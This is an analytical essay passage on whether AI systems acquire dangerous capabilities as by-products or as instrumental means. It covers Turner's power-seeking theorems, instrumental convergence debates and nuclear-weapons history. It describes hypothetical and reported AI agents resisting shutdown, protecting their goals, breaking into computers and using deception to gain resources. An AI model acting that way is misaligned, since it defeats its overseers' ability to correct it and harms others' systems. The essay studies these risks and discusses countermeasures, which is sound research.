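The best-known demonstration with chemicals came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug-discovery company. Fabio Urbina and three colleagues described it in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). The company's model proposed molecules that might work as medicines, and its scoring system normally penalised those predicted to be toxic. For a Swiss conference on how new technology might affect chemical and biological weapons, the researchers changed the scoring to reward predicted toxicity. In less than six hours,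 the model produced about 40,000 molecules that scored above their threshold. Some were known chemical warfare agents that were not in the training data. The researchers made none of the molecules, and wrote that they had hardly thought about misuse in decades of work.

This is good evidence that a dangerous ability doesn't need general intelligence, but weaker evidence that such abilities have to be built on purpose. The company had trained its software to predict toxicity in order to avoid it, and could hardly have designed safe drugs otherwise. The harmful use required a deliberate change, but most of what made that change effective was a by-product of medical research. The case therefore fits Nielsen's argument about useful and harmful truths quite well, except that the system was narrow.

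Turning a list of predicted poisons into a weapon would also take much more work. Some of the predictions were probably wrong, and somebody would still have had to make the substances, test them and avoid being caught. With a narrow tool, the user has to do all of that. In Transformer's example, the user is already an expert. A general system could do more of the expert's work, which would let many more people use the same tool.

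### Many services instead of one mind

Narrow tools could also together perform a very broad range of tasks, as the engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He thought people who worried about advanced AI had relied too heavily on the picture of a single mind pursuing goals, and he proposed looking instead at how developers produce AI systems and what those systems do. Developers choose a task, train a system to perform it, test the result and offer it as a service. Drexler thinks language translation, for example, could become superhuman and remain safe.

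AI can automate development too, so one of the services would create new services. If a hospital needed software for a task that no existing service could handle, it would ask the development service to make some. Over time the services together could come to do anything a general intelligence could do, though no single service could do it all. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services. The idea depends on a distinction between being able to learn a skill and already having it. A system that can learn almost any task need not be the one people use every day, and the one they use may have only the skills it needs.

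If AI developed in this way, a weapons-design service would exist only if somebody ordered one or put it together from other services, which is close to the view that dangerous abilities are deliberately built. But Drexler allows services to contain knowledge beyond their tasks, and he notes that broad knowledge of the world can improve translation. A service that translated chemistry papers well might contain a lot of knowledge about poisons. The development service is a bigger problem. If it could build any tool that a customer described, it could build a dangerous one, even if no existing service had that ability. Drexler accepts that AI services could empower bad actors.

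The standard reply to Drexler is that general systems will outcompete specialized services because they are cheaper and more flexible. A company can train one large model and spread the cost over thousands of uses, whereas every separate service needs its own data, testing and maintenance. A general model can also attempt a task nobody anticipated, and doesn't have to pass work between services that each handle only part of it. Drexler thinks, however, that a collection of services could be just as general and efficient, so general agents would offer no compelling advantage.

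So far, the market has mostly favoured general models over the specialised services Drexler described. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI combined a specialised coding model with the broader knowledge of a general one, and called the result a step towards "a single, general-purpose agent". Its security models are versions of its general models, and in August it still advised most defenders to start with a general one. In April it predicted that future models would rapidly overtake even the best purpose-built models of the time. Agents now divide large jobs among helpers, which looks a little like Drexler's services, but the helpers are often copies of the same general model. A helper that only has to check a spreadsheet may therefore also be able to write an exploit.

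## The case that capable agents acquire dangerous abilities as means

An AI agent checking a spreadsheet would need a reason to write an exploit, even if it were able to. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal could give it one. He expected advanced AI systems of every design to have certain "drives", tendencies that appear unless somebody explicitly counteracts them.

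Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute summary of his paper, describes a robot that cares only about playing chess. The robot can't play if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to resist. Extra computers would help it play better, so it also has a reason to break into other machines, copy itself and take resources. A faster algorithm would help in every later game, which gives it a reason to improve itself. A future version that preferred checkers would play less chess, so the robot has a reason to protect its goal. Because it cares only about chess, it doesn't care who gets hurt, and Omohundro expected it to behave "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

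*AI prediction case study 5*, an analysis of this forecast, finds strong evidence that an AI system could end up with such drives, but not that it very likely would. The same is true of the talk. The chess robot shows how a harmless goal could lead to a break-in, but Omohundro says little about the downsides of a break-in for the robot, or whether it could get computers more easily in some other way.

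### Different goals, similar means

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) developed the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a very intelligent machine could aim only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The thesis is about which goals are possible, not which ones developers will in fact produce, and training a system for a task presumably makes that task a more likely goal than counting sand.

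Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis may make some of an intelligent machine's behaviour predictable even if its intelligence does not fix its goals. He argues that achieving certain intermediate goals would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five such goals and, for each, describes conditions under which the reason to pursue it weakens or disappears.

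| Instrumental goal | Why it helps with most final goals | When it may not help |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal | The goal does not extend into the future, or a copy can carry on the work |
| Keeping final goals unchanged | A future self with the same goals will work towards them | Other agents will only make a deal with one that has visibly changed its goals |
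| Cognitive enhancement | Better reasoning leads to better decisions | The agent has reliable advisers, or learning costs too much |
| Better technology | The agent gets more from the same materials | Developing the technology costs more than it is worth to the agent |
| More resources | Matter, energy and time can serve almost any goal | Rivals already hold them, or the agent lacks a cheap way to gather and use them |

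Exceptions also occur in nature. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests the part of its brain it no longer needs.

Bostrom also thinks the word "drive" is misleading, because it suggests an urge that an agent has to resist. For example, nobody has a drive to fill in a tax return, but most people do it because trouble with the tax authorities would get in the way of nearly everything else they want.

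### From useful to dangerous

Bostrom's thesis joins a claim about what is useful to a claim about what agents will do. Arguments about dangerous capabilities usually add a further claim, about the form this behaviour will take:

1. Power, meaning resources, skills and freedom to act, is useful for most final goals.
2. A capable agent will therefore seek power.
3. Seeking power will include acquiring dangerous capabilities.

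An agent won't necessarily pursue everything that would help it achieve its goals. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow writes that a billion dollars might well help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money and would probably fail. Even when an agent does pursue something useful, it may not do so in a dangerous way. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) writes that he has many uses for money and is glad to be paid each month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

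In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith starts from the hypothesis that suitably intelligent, strategic agents will by default have instrumental incentives to gain and keep power. Gallow points out that a claim about incentives can mean that power would be valuable to the agent if it had some, or that it would be rational for the agent to seek power. The first claim is easier to establish, but only the second is much help in predicting behaviour.

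Writers also move quickly from power-seeking to particular dangerous acts. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on AI governance, gives a list much like Bostrom's and then names hacking, deception and manipulation as forms of power-seeking. Hacking can be a way to gain power, but so can earning money or asking for permission, and the convergence thesis does not establish which of these an agent will choose.

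### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known attempt to prove a result about what agents pursue. It models the world as a Markov decision process with a finite set of states. In each state, the agent chooses an action that determines how likely each next state is. A reward function R assigns a number to every state, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. A policy specifies an action for each state, and it is optimal if no other policy yields more discounted reward. V\*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy yields starting from state s.

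Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, so they average over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is the average. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in, and the fraction keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. A prisoner in a locked cell has little power in this sense, because he can achieve few goals from there.

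The argument also needs a definition of "most goals", since there are infinitely many reward functions. It starts with any reward function and shuffles which states get which rewards. An action tends to be optimal compared with an alternative if, for every starting reward function, at least as many of these shuffles favour the action as favour the alternative.

The main result for every discount rate is that the more flexible of two actions tends to be optimal if two conditions hold. First, everything the agent could do after the less flexible action must have a matching copy among the things it could do after the more flexible one. Second, the agent must be able to reach each of these sets of possibilities only by taking the corresponding action now.

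Exact copies are rare, so Turner and colleagues prove another result for agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time (γ = 1). The route doesn't affect that average, so only the places where an agent can end up for good need to match. Such agents therefore tend to avoid being shut down, because "off" is a single state with no way out, while staying on usually leads to many others. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour staying alive, including ones that are nothing like the game's own score.

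The theorem covers optimal agents in finite worlds that they can fully observe, and no real AI system meets those conditions. A follow-up by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extends the reasoning to many decision-makers that are not optimal, if changing their settings can redirect them towards different outcomes. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would gather resources at other agents' expense, and they caution that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power.

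### Putting a price on power

In a simple example, an agent can go left to a single outcome, A, or right to a hub from which it can choose B, C or D. The reward for each outcome is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. Going right is better unless A is the best of the four. Each outcome is equally likely to be best, so going right is better with probability 3/4.

Shuffling the rewards among the outcomes, as Turner and colleagues do, gives the same answer. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four outcomes, and 18 of them put the highest reward beyond the hub.

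Now suppose that reaching the hub costs c. Outcome A might be finishing a job with the tools at hand, and the hub might be acquiring a weapon first. The agent should go right only if the best of B, C and D exceeds A by more than c. If A is worth a, that happens with probability 1 − (a + c)³, as long as a + c is below 1. Averaging over the possible values of a gives

P(c) = ∫₀^(1−c) [1 − (a + c)³] da = 3/4 − c + c⁴/4

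| Cost of reaching the hub | Probability that the hub is worth it |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 27% |
| 0.75 | 8% |

A penalty of 0.25 for going to the hub, a quarter of the range of rewards, cancels the advantage of having three options instead of one. The hub still gives the agent more power in the ordinary sense, but an agent with random rewards is about as likely to skip it as to choose it.

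Risk has a similar effect. Suppose the hub is free, but the attempt to reach it fails with probability p and leaves the agent with nothing. The probability that the attempt is worth making is then 3/4 × (1 − p), which falls to 1/2 when p is 1/3.

Easier routes to the same outcomes matter even more. If going to the hub again reduces the agent's reward by 0.25, but the agent can reach B and C another way without that penalty, the hub is worthwhile only if D beats all three other outcomes by more than 0.25. The probability of that is (1 − 0.25)⁴/4, or about 8%. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues give a related example in which a position offers more power but is a detour for most reward functions. They use it to show that it isn't true by definition that optimal agents seek power.

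If reaching the hub doesn't reduce the agent's reward, only the order of the four rewards matters, but if it does, their sizes matter as well. Suppose reaching the hub subtracts 0.25. An agent whose rewards are 0.9, 0.85, 0.8 and 0.75 would never go there, however we assign them, because the best outcome beats the worst by only 0.15. If the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the hub is still worth reaching in three-quarters of the assignments. An agent that cares far more about one outcome than the others will therefore give up reward for power much more readily than an agent that would be content with several.

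Turner and colleagues' result for average reward ignores one-off losses, because they have no effect on an average over unlimited time. That may be reasonable for a machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi forever, but it poorly describes an agent with a task to finish. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing new technology would only delay the milk.

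Building a real weapon takes materials and time, and somebody might notice. An agent could instead buy what it needs, persuade people or settle for a slightly worse result. Two papers from 2026 can be read as disagreeing about how large these drawbacks are and how good the alternatives are. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats people's ability to override an AI as a disadvantage to the agent whatever its goal, which would make independence from people worth some effort and risk. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) suggests that an AI with a realistic prospect of operating away from Earth might find cooperation the fastest way to get there. The space scenario is very speculative, but like the free route to B and C, it illustrates how a good enough alternative can make an agent peaceful without changing what it ultimately wants.

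### Agents with random goals

The agent in the example cares only about the cost and where it ends up. Gallow asks what happens if an agent's desires can be about anything. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and selects her desires at random from all possible sets of desires. These desires are about complete ways the world could turn out, including which action she took.

In a single choice between two actions, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. This holds even when one of the actions would acquire resources, because for every set of desires that favours that action, an equally likely set opposes it just as strongly. Gallow does find some biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, and in many decisions she is more likely to keep her present desires than to change them. She also tends to choose actions that give her more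 choices later, as in the example of the hub.

But a bias towards having more choices can lead an agent to risk its own survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Other things being equal, she will probably play, because playing opens up more possible plans.

Gallow adds that an outcome can become more likely and still be unlikely. If you ask people for a number between one and a billion, they will say 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone will say either. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that existential catastrophe was the default outcome of creating a superintelligent machine. Gallow concludes that the biases he found give this claim at most weak support.

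The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a modest version of the thesis. He describes a situation by the set of "lotteries" it makes available, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. His agents also have random goals, but these concern only the final outcomes. He then proves different results for different kinds of power:

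- If one situation offers all the lotteries of another and some extra ones, a random agent is more likely to choose it.
- If it extends the range of lotteries in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Plentiful money or computing power might do this by improving the agent's chances whatever it wants.
- If it offers a larger range but of different outcomes, the agent is at least as likely to choose it, but not always more likely.

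Gallow objects to results of this kind. If power means an ability that an agent can have without giving anything up, it is useful, but so are birthday candles on the same terms, and nobody predicts that superintelligent machines will collect candles. Tarsney replies that the results still apply to choices that involve a sacrifice, because an agent that gains options in every direction will accept at least a small sacrifice or risk to get them. The results also give some support to older claims about particular goals, because survival and information normally increase what an agent can do.

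He concedes that in almost every real choice, each option closes off something that another leaves open. In many such cases, no ranking of the options by power will predict what an agent does unless we know something about its goals. He expects convergence to predict more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Similarly, in the worked example, if the hub led to 100 outcomes instead of three, the probability that it would be worth a loss of 0.25 would rise from 50% to about 74%.

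The disagreement between Gallow and Tarsney depends largely on what an agent can care about. Sia is as likely to detest having computers as to want what computers can do, so it seems a poor model of an agent that developers have trained to get software running. Such an agent is probably indifferent to most details of how the world turns out. If so, extra computing power is useful to it, and no random dislike offsets that benefit. Tarsney's model seems closer to the truth on this point. But developers also train agents to avoid particular methods, such as breaking the law. Those aversions give an agent reasons not to use dangerous means, and a model of final outcomes can easily leave them out.

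### Agents that people train

Thorstad criticised the power-seeking theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and developed the case in his 2026 paper. He accepts that most shuffles of an agent's rewards might favour avoiding shutdown, but doubts that we can learn much about the agent from this. As an example, he says he would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, but there are many more ways to harm her than to help her, so most shuffles of his values would make him a criminal. It doesn't follow that he is lucky to be harmless, because his upbringing and ability to learn made those other values unlikely.

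Turner and colleagues partly agree. They write that, without other information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking under their conditions. They add that we do have other information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The theorem is therefore a reason not to leave the reward function to chance, but it doesn't show how well training improves on chance.

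Training sometimes goes wrong. Researchers once rewarded an agent for having few visibly dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad discusses this and similar cases, but argues that the systems were very simple and the failures nowhere near catastrophic. Language models understand instructions much better than those systems did. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

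This is good evidence that the model knew what people would object to, but much weaker evidence about what an agent will do several hours into a difficult task. The break-in at Hugging Face is a reason not to infer one from the other. Thorstad makes a stronger point when he says that an argument for catastrophe has to show how much power agents will seek and how much others would lose as a result. The claim that agents will acquire dangerous abilities as means requires less, since an agent can break into a server without wanting to rule the world.

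One of Thorstad's objections concerns shutdown. Suppose designers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge collection of states that an agent can enter but never leave, and in which it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Then either telling a dangerous machine about Dreamland would pacify it, or a sensible machine would treat all those states as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second answer, but thinks that accepting it means giving up the method of counting states that made shutdown look unattractive.

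Defenders can reply that we should count only differences that matter to the agent. Under most goals about the outside world, all states in Dreamland are equally good, so Dreamland counts as one outcome, just as "off" does. The outside world still contains many outcomes that differ in value under such a goal. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on an assumption about what agents care about, and the theorem was attractive partly because it seemed to require no such assumption.

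Nathaniel Sharadin raises a more basic problem in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, and Sharadin argues that the leading philosophical accounts do not support dangerous convergence. On one account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more probable, but whether it does so depends on the alternative it is compared with. Breaking into a server makes an agent more likely to finish a calculation than doing nothing would, but perhaps no more likely than renting a server would. Decision theory avoids this difficulty because it compares the available actions with one another and needs no general account of promotion. But we must then know what the other actions are, so we can predict less from convergence in advance than Bostrom's wording suggests.

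Other critics reject one item on Bostrom's list, goal preservation. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If a man saving for a boat stops wanting one, he isn't failing to pursue anything he wants, because he no longer wants the boat. Likewise, an agent that abandons its goal breaks no rule about taking the means to its ends.

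The best answer is to consider the agent's choice before its desires change. Gallow describes an agent that can either keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make it choose the first prize. It judges these futures by its current desires. There are three possible results, and two of them require keeping its desires. If the values of all three are drawn independently from the same distribution, keeping its desires is better with probability 2/3, by the same reasoning as for the hub.

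Southan and colleagues may still be right that changing one's goals is not irrational. But a planner that judges the future by its present goals will often protect those goals anyway, which is the behaviour people worry about. The dispute matters fairly little for dangerous capabilities, since an agent willing to give up its goal tomorrow could still steal a password to achieve it today.

### Which dangerous abilities an agent would want

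If a moderate form of the thesis is true, capable agents usually adopt means that are useful and easy to acquire and that don't conflict with anything else they care about. Some dangerous abilities would then be much more likely than others. Data, computing power, money and other people's cooperation help with many tasks. Breaking into computers, deceiving people and persuading them are ways to get these resources, so agents with very different goals could all find such abilities useful.

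Agents might also acquire dangerous abilities by learning to defend themselves. In his post *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), Omohundro expects agents to protect their systems against intrusion, learn to detect deception and resist manipulation. Much of that skill would also be useful for attack, as it is when a model learns to repair software.

The convergence thesis predicts that agents will acquire hacking abilities much more clearly than it predicts that they will acquire biological or nuclear weapons. A pathogen does nothing for an agent that wants to repair software or deliver milk, and releasing one would kill people whose work the agent probably relies on. Such weapons are mainly useful for threatening, deterring or destroying opponents, so an agent without opponents would have little reason to want them. Bostrom notes that a world government unsure of its own stability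 might avoid technologies that made weapons of mass destruction easy to produce, because they could cause great destruction if the government fell apart. He adds that arms races, one of the usual reasons for developing new technology, would not apply to an agent without rivals.

The by-product view and the instrumental view would also strengthen each other. If a model already knows how to write exploits because its developers trained it to program, it needs no further effort to acquire the ability. The only drawbacks left are those of using it, such as the risk that someone notices, so an exploit may be worthwhile even for a small task like getting a file. An agent that first had to spend weeks learning to hack would probably find another way to get the file.

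If the thesis holds, leaving an ability out of a model may also protect people less than it seems to. An agent without the ability would sometimes have a reason to acquire it by studying, downloading a tool or asking another model for help. Omohundro expected a sufficiently powerful system to treat barriers to its own improvement as problems to solve. He was probably too quick to call attempts to stop it hopeless, since an agent with an easier option will avoid a barrier that takes a long time to get around.

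Developers can make a break-in less worthwhile to an agent without settling its ultimate goals. They can monitor the agent closely, so that a break-in is likely to fail, or train it to treat a break-in as seriously bad in itself. They can also give it a legitimate way to get what it needs. An agent that can request a file and receive it within a minute has little reason to steal it. Legitimate access will work less well for an agent whose task has no natural end, such as calculating digits of pi, because it could still use more computers after receiving all the ones it asked for.

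## Whether the atomic bomb was a by-product of physics

Nielsen's main example of a danger that came with deep understanding is the atomic bomb, which quantum mechanics helped make possible. Historians know a good deal about what the people involved wanted at each stage, so we can check how far the bomb was a by-product of physics. Some were curious about atoms, some were afraid of Germany, and by 1942 the American army was trying to build a weapon.

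### Curiosity about the nucleus

In 1932 James Chadwick, a physicist at Cambridge, discovered the neutron, a particle in the atomic nucleus that has no electric charge. He wanted to know what nuclei are made of, but his discovery also gave physicists a very good tool for disturbing them, because a nucleus does not repel an uncharged particle. Physicists were soon firing neutrons at one element after another.

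In a 1933 speech, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, said that anyone who expected to use atomic energy with the means then available was "talking moonshine" (*The Nuclear Age Begins*, an online collection of documents). In London, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany, read a newspaper report of the speech and disagreed. He realised that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each could set off another reaction, starting a nuclear chain reaction in which the number of reactions grew extremely fast. Szilard applied for a patent on the idea in 1934 and later assigned it to the British navy to keep it secret, because he saw that it might lead to bombs.

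However, he didn't know which element would work, and the ones he tested did not. He had thought of a weapon five years before anyone discovered the physics it required, and his idea did almost nothing to speed up that discovery.

Two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, made the missing discovery while studying what neutrons do to uranium. They expected to find elements about as heavy as uranium, but in December 1938 they found barium, which is only a little more than half as heavy. Hahn wrote to his long-time colleague Lise Meitner, an Austrian physicist of Jewish descent who had escaped to Sweden that summer. She and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two and released a great deal of energy for a single atom. Frisch named the process fission.

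None of these four people was looking for a weapon, so the discovery of fission fits the by-product view very well. If Hahn and Strassmann had missed the barium, somebody else would probably have discovered fission within a few years, because several laboratories were doing similar experiments by 1938. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had almost certainly split uranium in 1934 without noticing. The timing was largely luck, though, and governments could easily have learned of fission well before the war, or in the middle of it.

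### From a possibility to a programme

In early 1939 physicists in Paris and New York found that fission releases extra neutrons, which made Szilard's chain reaction plausible. By then their motives differed. Szilard, one of the New York experimenters, feared a German bomb, so he asked his colleagues not to publish. The Paris group was more interested in power stations and published anyway. Within months, every major government therefore had access to knowledge that had begun as a by-product of research.

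Most physicists still doubted that anyone could make a practical bomb. Natural uranium is mostly one isotope (a variety of an element with a particular weight), but a much rarer isotope splits far more readily. Frisch was by now in Birmingham, where he and another refugee physicist, Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb made from the rare isotope alone would need far less of it than people had assumed. Their figure was too low, but they were right that a bomb was feasible.

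The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940) estimated that an atomic bomb would have the force of about 1,000 tons of dynamite and would probably destroy the centre of a big city. Frisch and Peierls doubted that Britain would want to use it, because it would kill so many civilians. But Germany might be building one, and they argued that the best defence would be the threat of replying with a similar weapon. They saw the bomb as a goal of research and a means of deterrence.

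Officials might easily have ignored Frisch and Peierls. According to Linda Hall Library's *Rudolf Peierls*, the British committee on atomic energy was about to disband when their memorandum arrived. The government instead reconstituted it as the MAUD Committee. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* adds that the two men could not be members because they were refugees, but the chairman arranged for them to consult. In the summer of 1941, the committee reported that a bomb was feasible and might be ready by the end of 1943.

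The report greatly influenced the United States. President Roosevelt had received a warning letter from Albert Einstein, drafted with Szilard's help, in 1939, but the committee he set up in response began with a budget of only $6,000. In October 1941 he approved a much larger research effort, and in 1942 the army took charge of what became the Manhattan Project. Nearly three years passed between the discovery of fission and a serious American commitment, even though the basic physics was public and American physicists were among the best in the world.

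### What the money bought

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, which Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, puts at a little under 1% of total US spending on the war. Another weapons project, the B-29 bomber, cost about $3 billion, according to Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*. The bomb project directly employed more than 125,000 people at its peak. Because many workers soon left, it employed more than 500,000 over five years, according to the National Park Service's *Leaders of the Manhattan Project*.

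Most of the money was spent on making fuel for the bombs. The plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which mainly separated the rare isotope of uranium, received 63% of it. About 21% went to the Hanford site in Washington state, where reactors made plutonium, another bomb fuel, which hardly occurs in nature. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons, received about 4%. Hahn and Strassmann, by contrast, had used equipment that fits on a table.

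Nobody was going to build Oak Ridge out of curiosity, so by this stage the weapon was plainly the goal.

The project also illustrates how a weapon can outlast the original reason for building it. Many of the scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. By late 1944 it was fairly clear that Germany didn't have one, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else stayed. The United States dropped the bombs on Japan in August 1945, three months after Germany had surrendered.

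### Three programmes that started from the same physics

Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all had good physicists and wartime bomb programmes, but none had a bomb when the war ended. If the bomb had followed more or less automatically from the physics, they should have built one at about the same time as the United States.

Germany had a head start, since Hahn and Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin and the army had organised a uranium project by the autumn of 1939. But in early 1942 the army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and gave up control of the research. Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist on the project, told the armaments minister that a bomb would take years, and the scientists asked for very little money. Germany spent about a thousandth of what the United States did, and its researchers never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction.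 Historians disagree about whether Heisenberg held back on purpose. When he was a prisoner in England in August 1945, hidden microphones recorded his initial disbelief at the news about Hiroshima, which suggests that he did not know how to build a practical bomb.

The Japanese army and navy ran separate atomic bomb projects. In 1943 a group of physicists advising the navy concluded that a bomb was possible in principle, but that even the Americans probably couldn't make one before the war ended. Japan also lacked uranium and spare industrial capacity, and in April 1945 American bombers destroyed much of the army project's equipment.

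In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing about fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. Soviet spies had already obtained the MAUD Committee's findings, and Stalin approved a small programme. After Hiroshima he made it a top priority, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a close copy of an American bomb.

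These histories are easier to compare if we separate knowing that a bomb is possible, knowing how to design one, and having the material and industry to make one.

| Programme | Belief that a bomb was possible | Workable design | Material and industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, with Britain | Firm by 1941 | By 1945 | By 1945 |
| Germany | In principle, but not in time for the war | No | No |
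| Japan | In principle, but not in time for the war | No | No |
| Soviet Union | Firm by about 1943, partly through spies | In 1945, largely through spies | By 1949 |

The knowledge that a bomb was possible spread most easily, and after Hiroshima everyone had it. Designs were harder to get, but secrecy delayed other countries less than people had hoped. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory hired a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb using only public information, and they produced a credible design in about three years. The main obstacle was getting fissile material, as it was for the people Ted Taylor's remarks inspired. Even with a tested design, the Soviet Union needed four years and an enormous industrial effort to build a bomb.

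The failures in Germany and Japan are good evidence that physics alone does not produce a bomb, but they are not evidence that the governments weren't interested. Within about four years of the discovery of fission, at least five countries with very different aims were investigating the same weapon, which is roughly what instrumental convergence would predict. But most of them were at war with one another, and each feared that an enemy would get there first. In a peaceful world, the same physics might have led to power stations long before anybody paid for a bomb.

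### States that could build a bomb and have not

Since the 1950s, a country has been able to acquire, for peaceful reasons, much of the industry needed to make nuclear weapons. Nuclear latency means having the technology to build nuclear weapons without having built them. The most important technologies are enrichment, which increases the share of the rare isotope in uranium, and reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel.

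Most power stations run on lightly enriched uranium, while bombs need uranium that is much more highly enriched. But most of the effort of enrichment comes early in the process. Once a country can make reactor fuel, making weapons material is not much more difficult, as the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann notes in his 2008 dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*. Arms-control experts therefore worry about any new enrichment plant, whatever its owner intends.

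Smaller items cause similar problems. In 1998, while under United Nations trade restrictions, Iraq bought several hospital machines for breaking up kidney stones and ordered 120 spares of one part. Fuhrmann explains that the part can also be used in a nuclear weapon. Germany authorised the machines' export, but the spares never arrived.

Iran came closer to a nuclear weapon than most countries that have not built one. According to Levite and Dalton's *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, a senior Iranian official compared the country's work to making a car, saying that Iran had made the gearbox and the engine but that each had its own purpose. The former American energy secretary Ernest Moniz called Iran a "threshold state", meaning that it could get a weapon soon if its leaders decided to. Iran seems to have collected the parts partly to have that option, so its ability to build a weapon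 was not just a side effect of other work.

Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost Nuclear*, tried to measure how common latency is. Their dataset covers every known enrichment and reprocessing facility from 1939 to 2012, about 250 in all. They counted 31 countries that had developed the capacity to build nuclear weapons. Only ten of these built them: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa later dismantled its weapons, so nine countries have them today.

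About two-thirds of the states with the means to build a bomb therefore did not build one. That figure counts a country with a small laboratory, which might be many years from a bomb, the same as one with a large plant. Also, not all of the ten states that did build weapons were latent first in any meaningful sense. The United States, for example, built Oak Ridge for the bomb, so its capacity was not a by-product of a power industry.

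### Does peaceful technology lead to weapons?

If civilian nuclear technology makes a bomb easier to build, it might also make countries more likely to want one. A government that already has trained scientists and much of the equipment may be tempted to build a bomb, and the scientists may lobby for it.

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) examined more than 2,000 agreements, signed between 1950 and 2000, in which one country promised another nuclear technology, materials or know-how for peaceful use. Countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to complete them, especially if they faced threats to their security. Even training scientists seemed to increase the risk.

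The dissertation uses a similar method. It follows each country from year to year and estimates how much various factors change the rate at which countries without a weapons programme start one. One further agreement increased the rate by 11%, whereas having a long-standing military rival made it nearly ten times as high. But the effects of agreements multiply in this kind of model, so about 21 agreements would matter as much as a rival. The average country signed 15 over the half-century. Argentina went from 15 in 1968 to 23 in 1978, the year it started its programme by one account. Fuhrmann says this made its rate 88% higher, which is what we get by adding the effects. Multiplying them gives about 130%.

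A government planning a bomb will look for foreign help, so the plan could cause the agreements rather than the reverse. Fuhrmann tried to allow for this by estimating the two relationships together, and the effect of agreements remained. His method requires factors that influence the number of agreements without directly influencing the desire for a bomb, but one of those he used, rivalry with a superpower, presumably influences both. His result is suggestive, but he goes too far when he concludes that "we cannot have nuclear energy without nuclear weapons". Six of the ten countries that signed the most agreements have never built a bomb: Germany, Japan, Italy, Belgium, Argentina and the Netherlands.

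Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, studied power reactors instead of agreements and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He found 28 states that had a power reactor, or had started building one, and did not pursue nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2009. Seven of the 28 inherited their reactors when they became independent and four never finished theirs, which leaves 17 that built working reactors and did not pursue a bomb.

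He then compared the rate at which countries started weapons programmes between 1954 and 2000:

| Countries compared | With | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactor operating | 0.17% a year | 0.25% a year |
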